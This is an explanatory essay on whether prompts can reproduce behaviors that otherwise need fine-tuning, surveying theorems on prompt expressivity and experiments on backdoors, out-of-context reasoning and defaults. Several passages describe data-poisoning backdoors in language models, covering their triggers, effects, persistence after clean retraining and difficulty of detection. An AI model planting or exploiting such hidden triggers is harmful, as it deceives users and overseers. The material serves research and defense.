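# Backdoors, out-of-context reasoning and other behaviors that seem to need weight updates

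## What it means for a prompt to reach a behavior

A large language model is a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write a reply, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model reads to predict the next token, including its own earlier output.

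There are two ways to change what a model does. One is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on a chosen dataset. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes this change as the difference between each new weight matrix and the old one. The other way is to leave the weights unchanged and write a different prompt, which is the part of the context that a user or developer supplies. Developers usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes at the start of every conversation.

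In-context learning is when a model picks up a task, fact or pattern from its context with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will translate the fourth. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training produces this ability. Training text comes from many different sources, so a good predictor has to infer the kind of source from the text so far. In their experiments, they trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins with random biases. After n flips with h heads, the best possible estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so two heads in ten flips gives 0.25. A well-trained network comes close to this rule using only its activations,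 the temporary numbers it computes for each input.

### Three disputed behaviors

Some behaviors seem impossible to produce with a prompt. One is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted 250 documents in the training data of several models. In each document, the word SUDO in angle brackets came just before a run of random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish when the input contained that trigger and normal text otherwise.

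Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from learned information when neither that information nor the reasoning steps are in the context. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented chatbots, including that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, although the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models, which were weak by current standards, failed until the fine-tuning data included many paraphrases of each statement. Even then, they only partly succeeded when they had to combine two facts.

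The last is a default, which is what a model does when nothing in the context prompts it to do something else. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as though it came from the 19th century in general. Developers sometimes choose training because they want this kind of permanence. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes an attempt to get good tutoring out of a model by prompting. The results were unreliable, so the developers turned to fine-tuning for "more deeply embedded" behavior.

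### The formal question

Let f(θ, x) stand for the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to every possible reply to the text x. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ′. The question is whether there is one prompt P such that

f(θ, Px) = f(θ′, x) for every x,

where Px means the prompt followed by the input. If there is, the prompt reaches the trained behavior: the original model, given P, acts as the fine-tuned model does without it.

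The same prompt has to work for every input. If the prompt could change with the input, the problem would be nearly trivial, because whoever writes the prompt could look up the fine-tuned model's answer and tell the original model to repeat it. Theorists include this requirement in their definitions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, take a fixed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and a finite set of questions with answers, and look for a single prompt that works for all of them. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, likewise let the prompt depend on the function they want to reproduce but not on the query.

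Exact equality is too strict for real comparisons, so a tolerance is necessary. Yu and colleagues use the standard training loss, which averages −log p over the questions, where p is the probability the prompted model assigns to the right answer. A prompt solves the task with loss α if that average is at most α. For a single question, a loss of 0.1 means the model gives the right answer with probability of about 0.90.

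"Every x" also needs a limit, because some inputs will separate the two models whatever P says. For example, if both models are asked to repeat the text that came before the question, only the prompted model has anything to repeat. A claim about reach therefore applies to a chosen set of inputs, usually one too large to test in full. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's success on a random sample carries over to the rest of the distribution if the sample is large relative to the prompt's length. They also show that a prompt about as long as the sample can work on nearly everything in the sample and almost nothing outside it.

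*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) similarly describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviors that a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. This seems right, but the sets before and after fine-tuning can overlap, so a behavior that was trained into a model may already have been reachable by prompting the original.

### Four readings of "reach"

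People who ask whether a prompt could produce one of these behaviors may have quite different questions in mind.

Some behaviors are defined so that the relevant information must be absent from the context. A prompt that supplies the information therefore cannot produce them, by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a model that can produce the same German reply either because the prompt tells it to answer in German or because it recalls what it learned about Pangolin. Only recall counts as out-of-context reasoning, so if the prompt supplied the fact, the reply would no longer qualify, even if its wording were identical. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, requires that the reasoning itself not appear in the context.

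Definitions of a backdoor differ on whether a prompt alone could create one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) says that an adversary injects the trigger during training or fine-tuning, which rules out prompts. Anthropic describes backdoors as phrases that set off a behavior that would otherwise stay hidden, which leaves the question open. Disagreements about whether a backdoor "needs" weight updates can therefore come entirely from using different definitions.

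If the prompt may contain the information, but one prompt must match the whole input-output function, the question is which functions a fixed set of weights can compute as the prompt varies. This is a question about expressive power, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a prompt. An ordinary text prompt, which theorists call a hard prompt, is a string of tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors that the model receives in place of word vectors, so it can take values that no text produces. Hsu and Lai prove that soft prompts can make even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, and that longer prompts make the approximation closer. But Yu and colleagues prove that hard prompts of practical length cannot fit every task. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves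 that, in a single-layer transformer, extra soft tokens do not remove every limit.

A prompted model can do more if it may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is known as chain of thought. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next one. A model that first writes a hundred tokens of working runs through those layers a hundred more times and can read its intermediate results back from the context. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" at once has to combine two facts internally. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989, it then only has to recall who won the prize that year.

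In theory, allowing chain of thought greatly expands what a prompt can make a model compute. Yu and colleagues cite a proof by Qiu and colleagues that prompts are Turing complete for a suitably built transformer, meaning that for any function a computer can compute, there is a prompt that makes this transformer compute it. A result like this relies on written steps, because a fixed stack of layers cannot carry out a computation of arbitrary length in one pass. It also relies on weights that the theorists chose for the purpose, which training might not produce. Allowing chain of thought also means that only the final answers of the prompted and fine-tuned models can be expected to match, because the prompted model's full output now includes working that the fine-tuned model may never write.

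Practitioners usually want a narrower kind of reach, in which the prompt is short enough to use and someone can find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable hard prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that useful prompts are typically hard to write. It does mean that a failed search is weak evidence that no prompt exists.

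Trying every possible prompt is feasible only in tiny settings. Genewein and colleagues could try every hard prompt of six tokens because their coin-flip alphabet has two symbols, which makes 64 prompts. One of the small language models that Khilar studied has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which makes about 1.4 × 10²⁸ prompts of that length. Even when someone finds a prompt that works, it takes up part of the context every time the model uses it. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) point out in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* that a weight update, by contrast, adds nothing to long-term storage.

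### One rule, given by prompt and by training

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French if the message contains a certain code word, and in English otherwise. The developer can write that rule into the system prompt, or train the model on many texts in which the code word comes just before a passage of French, mixed with ordinary English texts that lack the code word.

Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, trained a backdoor into a family of French-English models by planting a phrase of three Latin words in the training data. The technical report *Gaperon* (2025) finds that when the phrase follows English text, the smallest model switches to French 91.2% of the time and the largest 99.3%. Because the models are bilingual, the backdoor training did not have to teach them French from scratch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and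 colleagues, 2026) ranks the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) by how much they contributed to the triggered switch, and again by how much they contributed to ordinary French or German. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model and language.

If the original model follows its system prompt reliably, the two versions give the same answers: French after the code word, English everywhere else. They may still differ on inputs that resemble the code word. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the three Latin words and found that the middle-sized model still switched at least 96% of the time for four of the five wrong orders, but only 69.8% when the order was reversed. Nobody specified this pattern, but under the formal definition, a prompt that reached the model's behavior would have to reproduce it, including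 the 69.8%. A developer who only wanted the original rule would hardly care.

Beyond their answers, the two versions differ in how easily the rule can be found, which matters for detecting backdoors. Anyone with access to the full context can read the rule in the system prompt, though a user of a chat service may not have that access. The trained rule appears nowhere in the text, and Khilar notes that ordinary behavior gives no hint of a trigger phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. The rule's effect can also be hard to detect inside the model. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English by a model's internal activations. Through much of the middle and later layers, these classifiers labeled the triggered text as English, just before the model produced French.

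The two methods also differ in how they can be undone. Deleting the sentence from the system prompt restores the old behavior in the next conversation. Training can be undone just as cleanly if someone kept a copy of the original weights. Without a copy, one option is to keep training on clean data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this weakened a similar English-to-German trigger only slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned samples into training.

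Whoever writes the system prompt controls the prompted version of the rule, but anyone who can alter the training data can influence the trained version. Souly and colleagues stress that this may include strangers who publish pages on the public web.

The equation f(θ, Px) = f(θ′, x) does not include visibility, removal or control, so two people can agree that a prompt reaches the French-answering behavior and still disagree about whether the result is a backdoor.

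Research supports three views of how prompts compare with weight updates. The first is that no prompt can produce some behaviors. Genewein and colleagues identify targets that a model can match only if its weights change. The second is that prompts and weight updates have the same effect. For example, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that adding context to a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in its weights, and *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weight edit replaced a prompt phrase with no loss of accuracy. The third is that models learn different things from the same data when it is in the prompt than when they are trained on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this when they observe that prompted models draw logical inferences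 that models given standard fine-tuning miss.

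## The case that some behaviors are beyond any prompt

The simplest argument that prompting has limits is that there are fewer short prompts than behaviors. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, the user types one token, and the model answers with one token. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign an answer to each possible input, but only ten one-token prompts. A prompt would need at least ten tokens for there to be as many prompts as assignments. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses this argument to show that short text prompts cannot specify every possible map from inputs to answers.

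This argument holds for any architecture, but it only limits how much information a prompt can carry. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt carries at most about 15,600 bits. A million trained 16-bit parameters could hold 16 million bits, about as much as a million-token prompt. A large table of arbitrary answers therefore needs a long prompt, while a simple rule, such as answering in French after a code word, may need only a sentence.

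The argument also fails for soft prompts, because even one freely chosen vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft token can select any of the 10¹⁰ maps. Theorists have to look at how a network processes prompts to show that prompts are limited in kind as well as in size.

### What a prefix does inside an attention layer

In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from other positions. For position i, the layer computes a score s_ij for every position j that it can read. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

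A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

The output at position i is the weighted average t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from the token at position j.

Now put one extra token in front of the text, with its own vector v₀. The scores among the original tokens stay the same, because they depend only on those tokens and on the model's weights. The sum in the denominator gains one term. If the extra token takes a share a_i of the attention at position i, the result is

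A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij
t′_i = (1 − a_i) t_i + a_i v₀

For example, suppose a position gives weight 0.6 to one word and 0.4 to another. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The first word still gets 1.5 times the weight of the second. The output is now half of the old output plus half of v₀. The user's text affects how much of v₀ the layer adds, but not the direction of v₀. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, since it can change the matrices that produce the scores and turn 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.9.

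A longer prefix supplies several vectors, so it could in principle add a different blend of them for each input. But Petrov and colleagues found that the blend hardly changes with trained prefixes, because attention divides among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

The derivation assumes that the prompt comes before the text and that the text's vectors enter the layer unchanged. For an ordinary prompt, the second assumption is guaranteed only at the first layer. Petrov and colleagues state their result for prefix-tuning, a method that puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Any hard or soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that prefix-tuning can't.

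They tested the idea on small models trained from scratch. A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort lists of ten digits in ascending order, and got 91% of lists exactly right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. A one-token prefix trained for the same task scored 0%, because the head kept attending to the smallest digits first.

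Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

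A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-token prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which the model had never seen as a single task. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The comparison with weight updates came from a four-layer model, where LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weight matrices, reached 92% on the counting task. A 12-token prefix with the same number of trained numbers scored 0%.

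The derivation predicts the failure in the one-layer model. The failures in deeper models are weaker evidence because they show only that training did not find a working prefix.

In a deeper network, a prefix can change the attention ratios, because the vector it adds in the first layer becomes part of the second layer's input and affects the scores there. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Apart from scaling, the new score between positions i and j is the old score plus a constant, a term that depends on i and a term that depends on j. The term that depends on j can make a token attract more attention from every position, so a prefix could make the second layer favor digits over letters. But unlike fine-tuning, a prefix cannot directly give that layer a new way of comparing two tokens with each other.

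Real language models have dozens of layers, with further processing between them. In *Prefix-Tuning+*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion weights. The prefixes changed the model's attention patterns substantially but still performed badly. Prefix-tuning scored 5.6% at labeling emotions in text, compared with 36.2% for LoRA, and 61.3% at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, compared with 90.1% for LoRA.

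Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the attention share a_i. A prefix that is long compared with the input takes so much attention that the input has little influence, while a short prefix has little influence when the input is long. This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the difficulty of training prefixes. Every written instruction corresponds to some prefix, so the best possible prefix is at least as good as the best written instruction of the same length.

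Petrov and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that prefix-tuning is "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and that such methods "cannot learn novel tasks" that need new attention patterns. They softened these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" in the revised version. The revised wording fits the evidence better, since the proof covers one layer and the experiments use toy tasks.

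### Datasets that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* uses the same averaging property to prove that, for a one-layer transformer, there are tasks that no prompt of any length can solve. One such task has only two examples, both with two-token inputs that end in the same token. At that last token, the model must produce a different vector for each example.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the attention outputs at the shared last token in the two examples when there is no prompt, and let g₁ and g₂ be the outputs that would lead to the right answers. With a prompt, the layer outputs a weighted average of t₁ and p in the first example and a weighted average of t₂ and p in the second, where p is the output if that token attended only to the prompt. The vector p is the same in both examples because they share the last token and the prompt.

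To move t₁ to g₁, the vector p must lie on the line from t₁ through g₁, beyond g₁. To move t₂ to g₂, p must also lie on the line from t₂ through g₂. If the two lines never meet, no prompt can do both. For example, if t₁ = (0, 0) and g₁ = (1, 0), then p must be on the horizontal axis. If t₂ = (0, 1) and g₂ = (1, 1), then p must also be on a parallel line one unit higher. A longer prompt gives more ways to choose p, but p is still a single point, so it can't be on both lines.

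Changing the weights solves the problem easily. The two attention outputs differ, so the feedforward network, which processes each position separately after attention, can learn to map each one to the right answer. In experiments with three datasets of this kind, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point. LoRA and fine-tuning the feedforward network each brought the error almost to zero.

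The theorem requires a single attention head with full-rank matrices, which do not collapse any dimension of their input, and enough dimensions to keep the lines apart. Only an exact match counts as success. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the full-rank assumption fails for typical models. In BERT-base, an early language model, each head works with 64 of 768 dimensions. They prove a similar result for several heads without this assumption and extend it to approximate matches. Their result still requires a limit on the size of the feedforward weights and covers only one layer.

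For deeper networks, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* shows that no prompt can make two different inputs produce the same output vector if none of the network's attention or feedforward blocks can enlarge the difference between two inputs. This seems a weak restriction on a language model, because many different output vectors lead to the same choice of token. The paper lists extending its two-example construction to several layers as future work.

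Meyer and colleagues get a bound for any number of layers by extending the counting argument to soft prompts. There are infinitely many soft prompts, but nearly identical ones produce nearly identical outputs. The researchers therefore divide the space of prompts into regions small enough that outputs within each region differ too little to matter, and count the regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, while the number of distinguishable lists of answers grows exponentially with the number of answers in the list. Once there are far more lists than regions, almost all lists are out of reach of any prompt of that length.

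The number of question-answer pairs a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. The proof assumes that token vectors have a maximum size r and that the transformer cannot magnify a difference between two inputs by more than a fixed factor L. Both assumptions are reasonable for a real model, whose vocabulary is finite. But the bound does not distinguish prompts from weights, because a given number of weights can also store only a limited amount. The LoRA construction in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* likewise uses a number of trained values proportional to the number of examples.

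Meyer and colleagues also prove a cap on memorization that holds however long the prompt is. They treat a very long prompt as a distribution over token vectors, and only a limited number of such distributions differ enough to matter. However, the cap grows roughly as (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. Even if 2Lr were only 2, a model with 768 dimensions would have a cap above 10²³¹ items. They present the theorem as a formal proof of the observed decline in performance on long contexts, but it is hard to see how such a large cap could explain it.

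Yu and colleagues prove two more results about length, this time for text prompts. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its share of the attention falls as the model writes, and the average loss per token ends up almost the same as without a prompt. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the question's share of the attention falls, and the model becomes almost equally likely to give that answer to any other question with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

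These theorems hold for every transformer of the type they define, but the lengths at which they take effect depend on the weights. A token whose attention score is 10 points higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight, so it can hold half of the attention even when 22,000 other tokens have the lower score. In a model trained to find details in long documents, the dilution might begin only at lengths that nobody uses.

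### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues derive limits from the training data instead of the architecture. They call each source of pretraining text a task. A network that learns to predict the text as well as possible behaves like a mixture of predictors, one for each task:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far)

Here τ stands for a task. Before any text, each task's weight is its share of the pretraining data. As text comes in, Bayes' rule raises the weight of tasks that made the text likely and lowers the weight of the others.

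On this account, a prompt is evidence about which task is under way. It can shift weight among the tasks in the mixture, but it cannot change how the model performs any of them or add a new one. Genewein and colleagues show that an optimal prompt exists if the target is a single task that had some weight in pretraining. A long enough text typical of that task will then move nearly all the weight to it.

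Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks, because evidence in the prompt tends to concentrate probability on one of them. It may also fail if the target includes a task that is substantially different from everything in pretraining. Smaller differences are less of a problem. For example, a model trained on coins across the full range of biases will cope with a particular bias it never saw.

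They tested the problem with mixtures on their two coin-flip networks, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. Both had learned from sequences of 100 flips, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. As a result, after h heads in n flips, both predict that the next flip will be heads with a probability of about (h + 1)/(n + 2).

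The easier target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The ideal predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.2, whatever the earlier flips were. After a prompt of six flips with one head, the pretrained rule predicts 2/8 = 0.25, but two more heads raise that to 4/10 = 0.40. After a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads, it predicts 0.206, and two more heads raise that only to 0.221. Text prompts therefore approach the ideal as they get longer. In the experiment, none of the 64 six-flip text prompts reached the optimum, but a soft prompt of length 6 did in both networks.

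The harder target was an even mix of two coins, one with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8. Each sequence came from one of the two, and the predictor had to work out which. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 0.8 one, so the probability of another head is about 0.80.

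| Predictor | Before any flip | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two-coin mix | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained rule, no prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained rule, prompt of two heads and two tails | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Without a prompt, the pretrained rule's prediction is nearly right after one head but much too high after ten, because the rule still gives weight to coins with a bias above 0.8. A prompt can correct this, but it must contain equal numbers of heads and tails, since the target starts at 0.50. Two of each lower the prediction after ten heads to 13/16, or 0.81, but they also lower the prediction after one head to 4/7, or 0.57, when it should be 0.68. Adding more balanced flips makes the prediction rise more slowly, while the target rises quickly and then levels off at 0.80.

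Pretraining gave equal weight to every bias, and from that starting point any sequence of flips produces a distribution over biases with a single peak. The target distribution has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, so no sequence of flips can produce it.

In the experiment, no prefix of length 6, text or soft, reached the optimum for the mix. Lengthening the soft prompts to 25 helped only slightly. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer both reached the optimum and stayed there on sequences longer than those used for tuning.

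The theorem does not cover soft prompts, because no sequence of flips corresponds to them, so their failure has only been shown experimentally. That failure may also depend on what the network had learned. When Genewein and colleagues trained a soft prompt for a transformer with random weights, the transformer's predictions came fairly close to optimal for the same mix, but they soon got worse beyond the length used for tuning.

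Even for text prompts, the result depends on the pretraining data. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, the predictor would give both equal weight after a balanced prompt. If it had used every bias except those between 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave two separate groups of biases, one on each side of the gap. Genewein and colleagues also construct pretraining data in which each sequence begins with a short program that determines what kind of coin follows. A predictor trained on this data can match any mixture that a program can specify, because the prompt can state the mixture directly.

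The question also applies to Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical ideal that averages over every source a computer could simulate. A long enough prompt can bring its predictions as close as desired to any computable target. It is an open problem whether a short prompt can always do so.

### What carries over to large models

Genewein and colleagues call the construction with programs artificial and unlike the way developers train today's leading models. It seems less far-fetched for models trained on human writing than for a coin predictor, because books and web pages are full of instructions and descriptions that determine what comes next. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that a mixture over programs may describe large models better.

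A developer can tell such a model that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and ask for the chance of a second head after a first. A model that knows Bayes' rule can write out the calculation and arrive at 0.68. The coin predictor could not be told this, because its only evidence was flips. The formal definition of reach requires the model to assign "heads" a probability of 0.68 as the next token, which is different from stating the number, though a practical user might only want the number.

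Written reasoning also weakens the argument from attention patterns. That argument concerns how the model reads a given text, and each written step adds to the text. A model that can already sort a list in ascending order and reverse a list could sort in descending order by writing out the ascending list and then reversing it, with no new attention pattern. It would need enough room to write, though. If it has to answer immediately, the limits on a single pass still apply.

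Petrov and colleagues accept that prompting can be powerful when a model has general skills to draw on, such as basic algorithms. They expect it to fail on tasks that are not algorithmic, such as translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. None of the theorems proves this. A dictionary and a grammar can fit in a long prompt, so the outcome depends on how well the model can apply them.

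It is also hard to say what counts as a new task for a large model. In the sorting experiments, the researchers wrote the training data themselves, so they knew that counting repeated digits was new. Nobody can list everything a large model learned from its training data, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "substantially new" hard to apply. The reasoning can become circular if every successful prompt is taken as proof that the skill was already there. Petrov and colleagues similarly take the success of prompts that get past a model's safety training as a sign that the training hid the unwanted skills without removing them. That may well be true, but their theorem covers only a single layer, so it cannot show whether they are right.

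These limits are consistent with the proofs that prompts can be universal, because in those proofs the transformer's weights are chosen for that purpose. The theorems in this section that cover arbitrary weights either apply to a single layer or concern length and quantity.

None of these objections defeats the counting argument. A model can use only the information in its weights, the prompt and the user's input, however long it reasons. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model 10,000 random eight-digit numbers, one for each of 10,000 invented names. The numbers contain about 266,000 bits of information. If the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, a prompt that gave the original model the same knowledge would need at least 17,000 tokens for almost any such list, even with a perfect encoding.

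## The case that prompts and weight updates do the same work

Current models can process a prompt of 17,000 tokens, so the counting argument does not rule out the view that some long enough prompt could do whatever training can do. The strongest theoretical support for this view comes from proofs that one fixed set of weights can compute almost anything, depending on the prompt.

### Prompts as lookup tables and programs

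Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, describes how one of these proofs came about. After showing that a prefix cannot change the attention ratios within the user's text, Petrov looked for two functions that no single transformer could produce under different prompts. The search failed, and Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, instead proved that one specially constructed attention head can approximate any smooth function of one input vector if it has the right prefix.

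The head uses the prefix as a lookup table. Each prefix vector stores a sample input p_k together with g(p_k), the value of the target function g at that point. For a user's input x, the head outputs

Σ_k exp(λ x·p_k) g(p_k) / Σ_k exp(λ x·p_k)

The inputs all have length 1, so the dot product x·p_k is larger when p_k is closer to x. The output is therefore an average of the stored values, weighted toward the nearest samples. The constant λ, also part of the prefix, sets how strong this weighting is. For example, suppose the table has two entries with values 10 and 20, whose dot products with x are 1.0 and 0.8. With λ = 5, the first entry gets 73% of the weight and the output is 12.7. With λ = 50, the output is almost exactly 10.

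This is compatible with the earlier limit on attention, because each user token attends to the table instead of to the rest of the user's text.

For inputs of several tokens, Petrov and colleagues add layers. Two attention layers pack the whole input into a single number, somewhat like interleaving the digits of 12 and 34 to make 1324. Further layers then look up the output for each position. This takes T + 2 attention layers for an input of T tokens, however small the permitted error.

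However, the prefix can become very long. If the inputs lie on an m-dimensional sphere and the permitted error is ε, the prefix length in the proof grows like (1/ε)^(4m² + 14m + 10). At m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by about 6 × 10¹¹³. The number of weights in a trained network would grow only 256-fold by the usual estimate. Petrov and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight, so a much shorter prefix might be enough.

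The number of prompt tokens needed also depends on the network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives an eight-layer construction in which a specially designed activation function in the first layer greatly reduces the number the proof requires.

A prompt can also work as a program. Recurrent networks have no attention and store what they have read in a memory of fixed size, so they cannot look back at a table in the prompt. Petrov wrote a small programming language that compiles into weights for these networks, and used it to build networks that read a description of a function from the prompt and apply it to the query. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing complete using a single transformer of finite size. That transformer loses little efficiency, because it nearly matches the complexity bounds of transformers of unlimited size.

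### The order of the quantifiers

These theorems have the following form:

There are weights θ such that, for every target function g and every error ε > 0, there is a prompt P for which f(θ, Px) is within ε of g(x) for every x.

(The Turing completeness theorem covers computable functions and needs no ε.) In this statement the weights are chosen before the target, so a single model has to work for every target. The classical theorems about neural networks allow different weights for each target, so the prompting theorems are stronger in this respect.

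But these theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. They don't establish what a particular pretrained model can do, which would take a result about that model's own weights. A model whose weights are all zero, for example, gives the same output whatever the prompt.

Petrov and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the weights in their construction for sequences, and they leave open which functions a real pretrained transformer can approximate. They find it more plausible that a prompt could make a real model apply a new function to each token separately. They suggest that prompts work in practice by changing how the model processes individual tokens, while the attention patterns from pretraining combine information across tokens. If so, prompts could teach many new tasks, but not those that need new attention patterns.

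Hsu and Lai's theorem about random weights partly answers the objection that the weights are special. It holds for almost every draw of the weights from a normal distribution, so nobody has to design them. The proof also uses a table of sample points. For each entry, Hsu and Lai solve a system of linear equations to find a prompt vector that acts as the desired entry under the given weights. The equations have a solution if the weight matrices meet a mild rank condition. Random matrices almost always meet this condition, and trained ones might too.

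This network is still much simpler than a language model. It has one layer, the user's input is a single vector and the output is a single number. Accuracy also improves slowly as the prompt grows if the inputs vary along many dimensions. For a function with a bounded slope and inputs that vary along one dimension, a prompt 1,000 times as long cuts the squared error by a factor of about 100. With ten dimensions, cutting the error by a factor of only 10 requires a prompt about a million times as long. The prompt vectors may also have to be very large, which is a problem because real models rescale their activations between layers. Petrov lists this rescaling as a gap between the universality proofs and deployed transformers.

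Most of these constructions also concern continuous functions of vectors, while language models work with discrete tokens. Petrov's results for recurrent networks do include functions of token sequences, so the 2025 survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* overstates the gap when it describes prompting for discrete functions as unexplored. Petrov and colleagues also sketch how a string of ordinary tokens could encode each soft token, but this again works only if the model has suitable weights.

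Prompts could do the same work as fine-tuning without being able to reproduce every function. Fine-tuning usually starts from a capable model and changes it modestly, so a prompt would only have to reproduce functions near the one the model already computes. For these functions, the theorem by Genewein and colleagues about single pretraining tasks may be more relevant, because it concerns trained predictors. The theorem assumes an ideal predictor, but they argue that models will come closer to this ideal as they improve.

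### A prompt rewritten as a weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any weights, adding a prompt has the same effect on a given input as a particular change to the weights.

Consider one transformer block, in which an attention layer feeds a feedforward network whose first step is to multiply by a matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output at the user's token x without any context, and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes first. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes up for removing the context:

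(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

If δ = A(C, x) − A(x) is the difference that the context makes, this simplifies to ΔW A(x) = Wδ. One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying both sides by A(x) confirms the solution, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving Wδ. The solution is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the same vector. Of all the changes that work, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It exists whenever A(x) is not zero.

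Real transformers have many blocks, with connections that carry information around each layer. The full theorem handles these by also changing a bias vector in each block. Dherin and colleagues tested it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. When they removed the context and changed the weights, every block's outputs matched the originals to about one part in a million.

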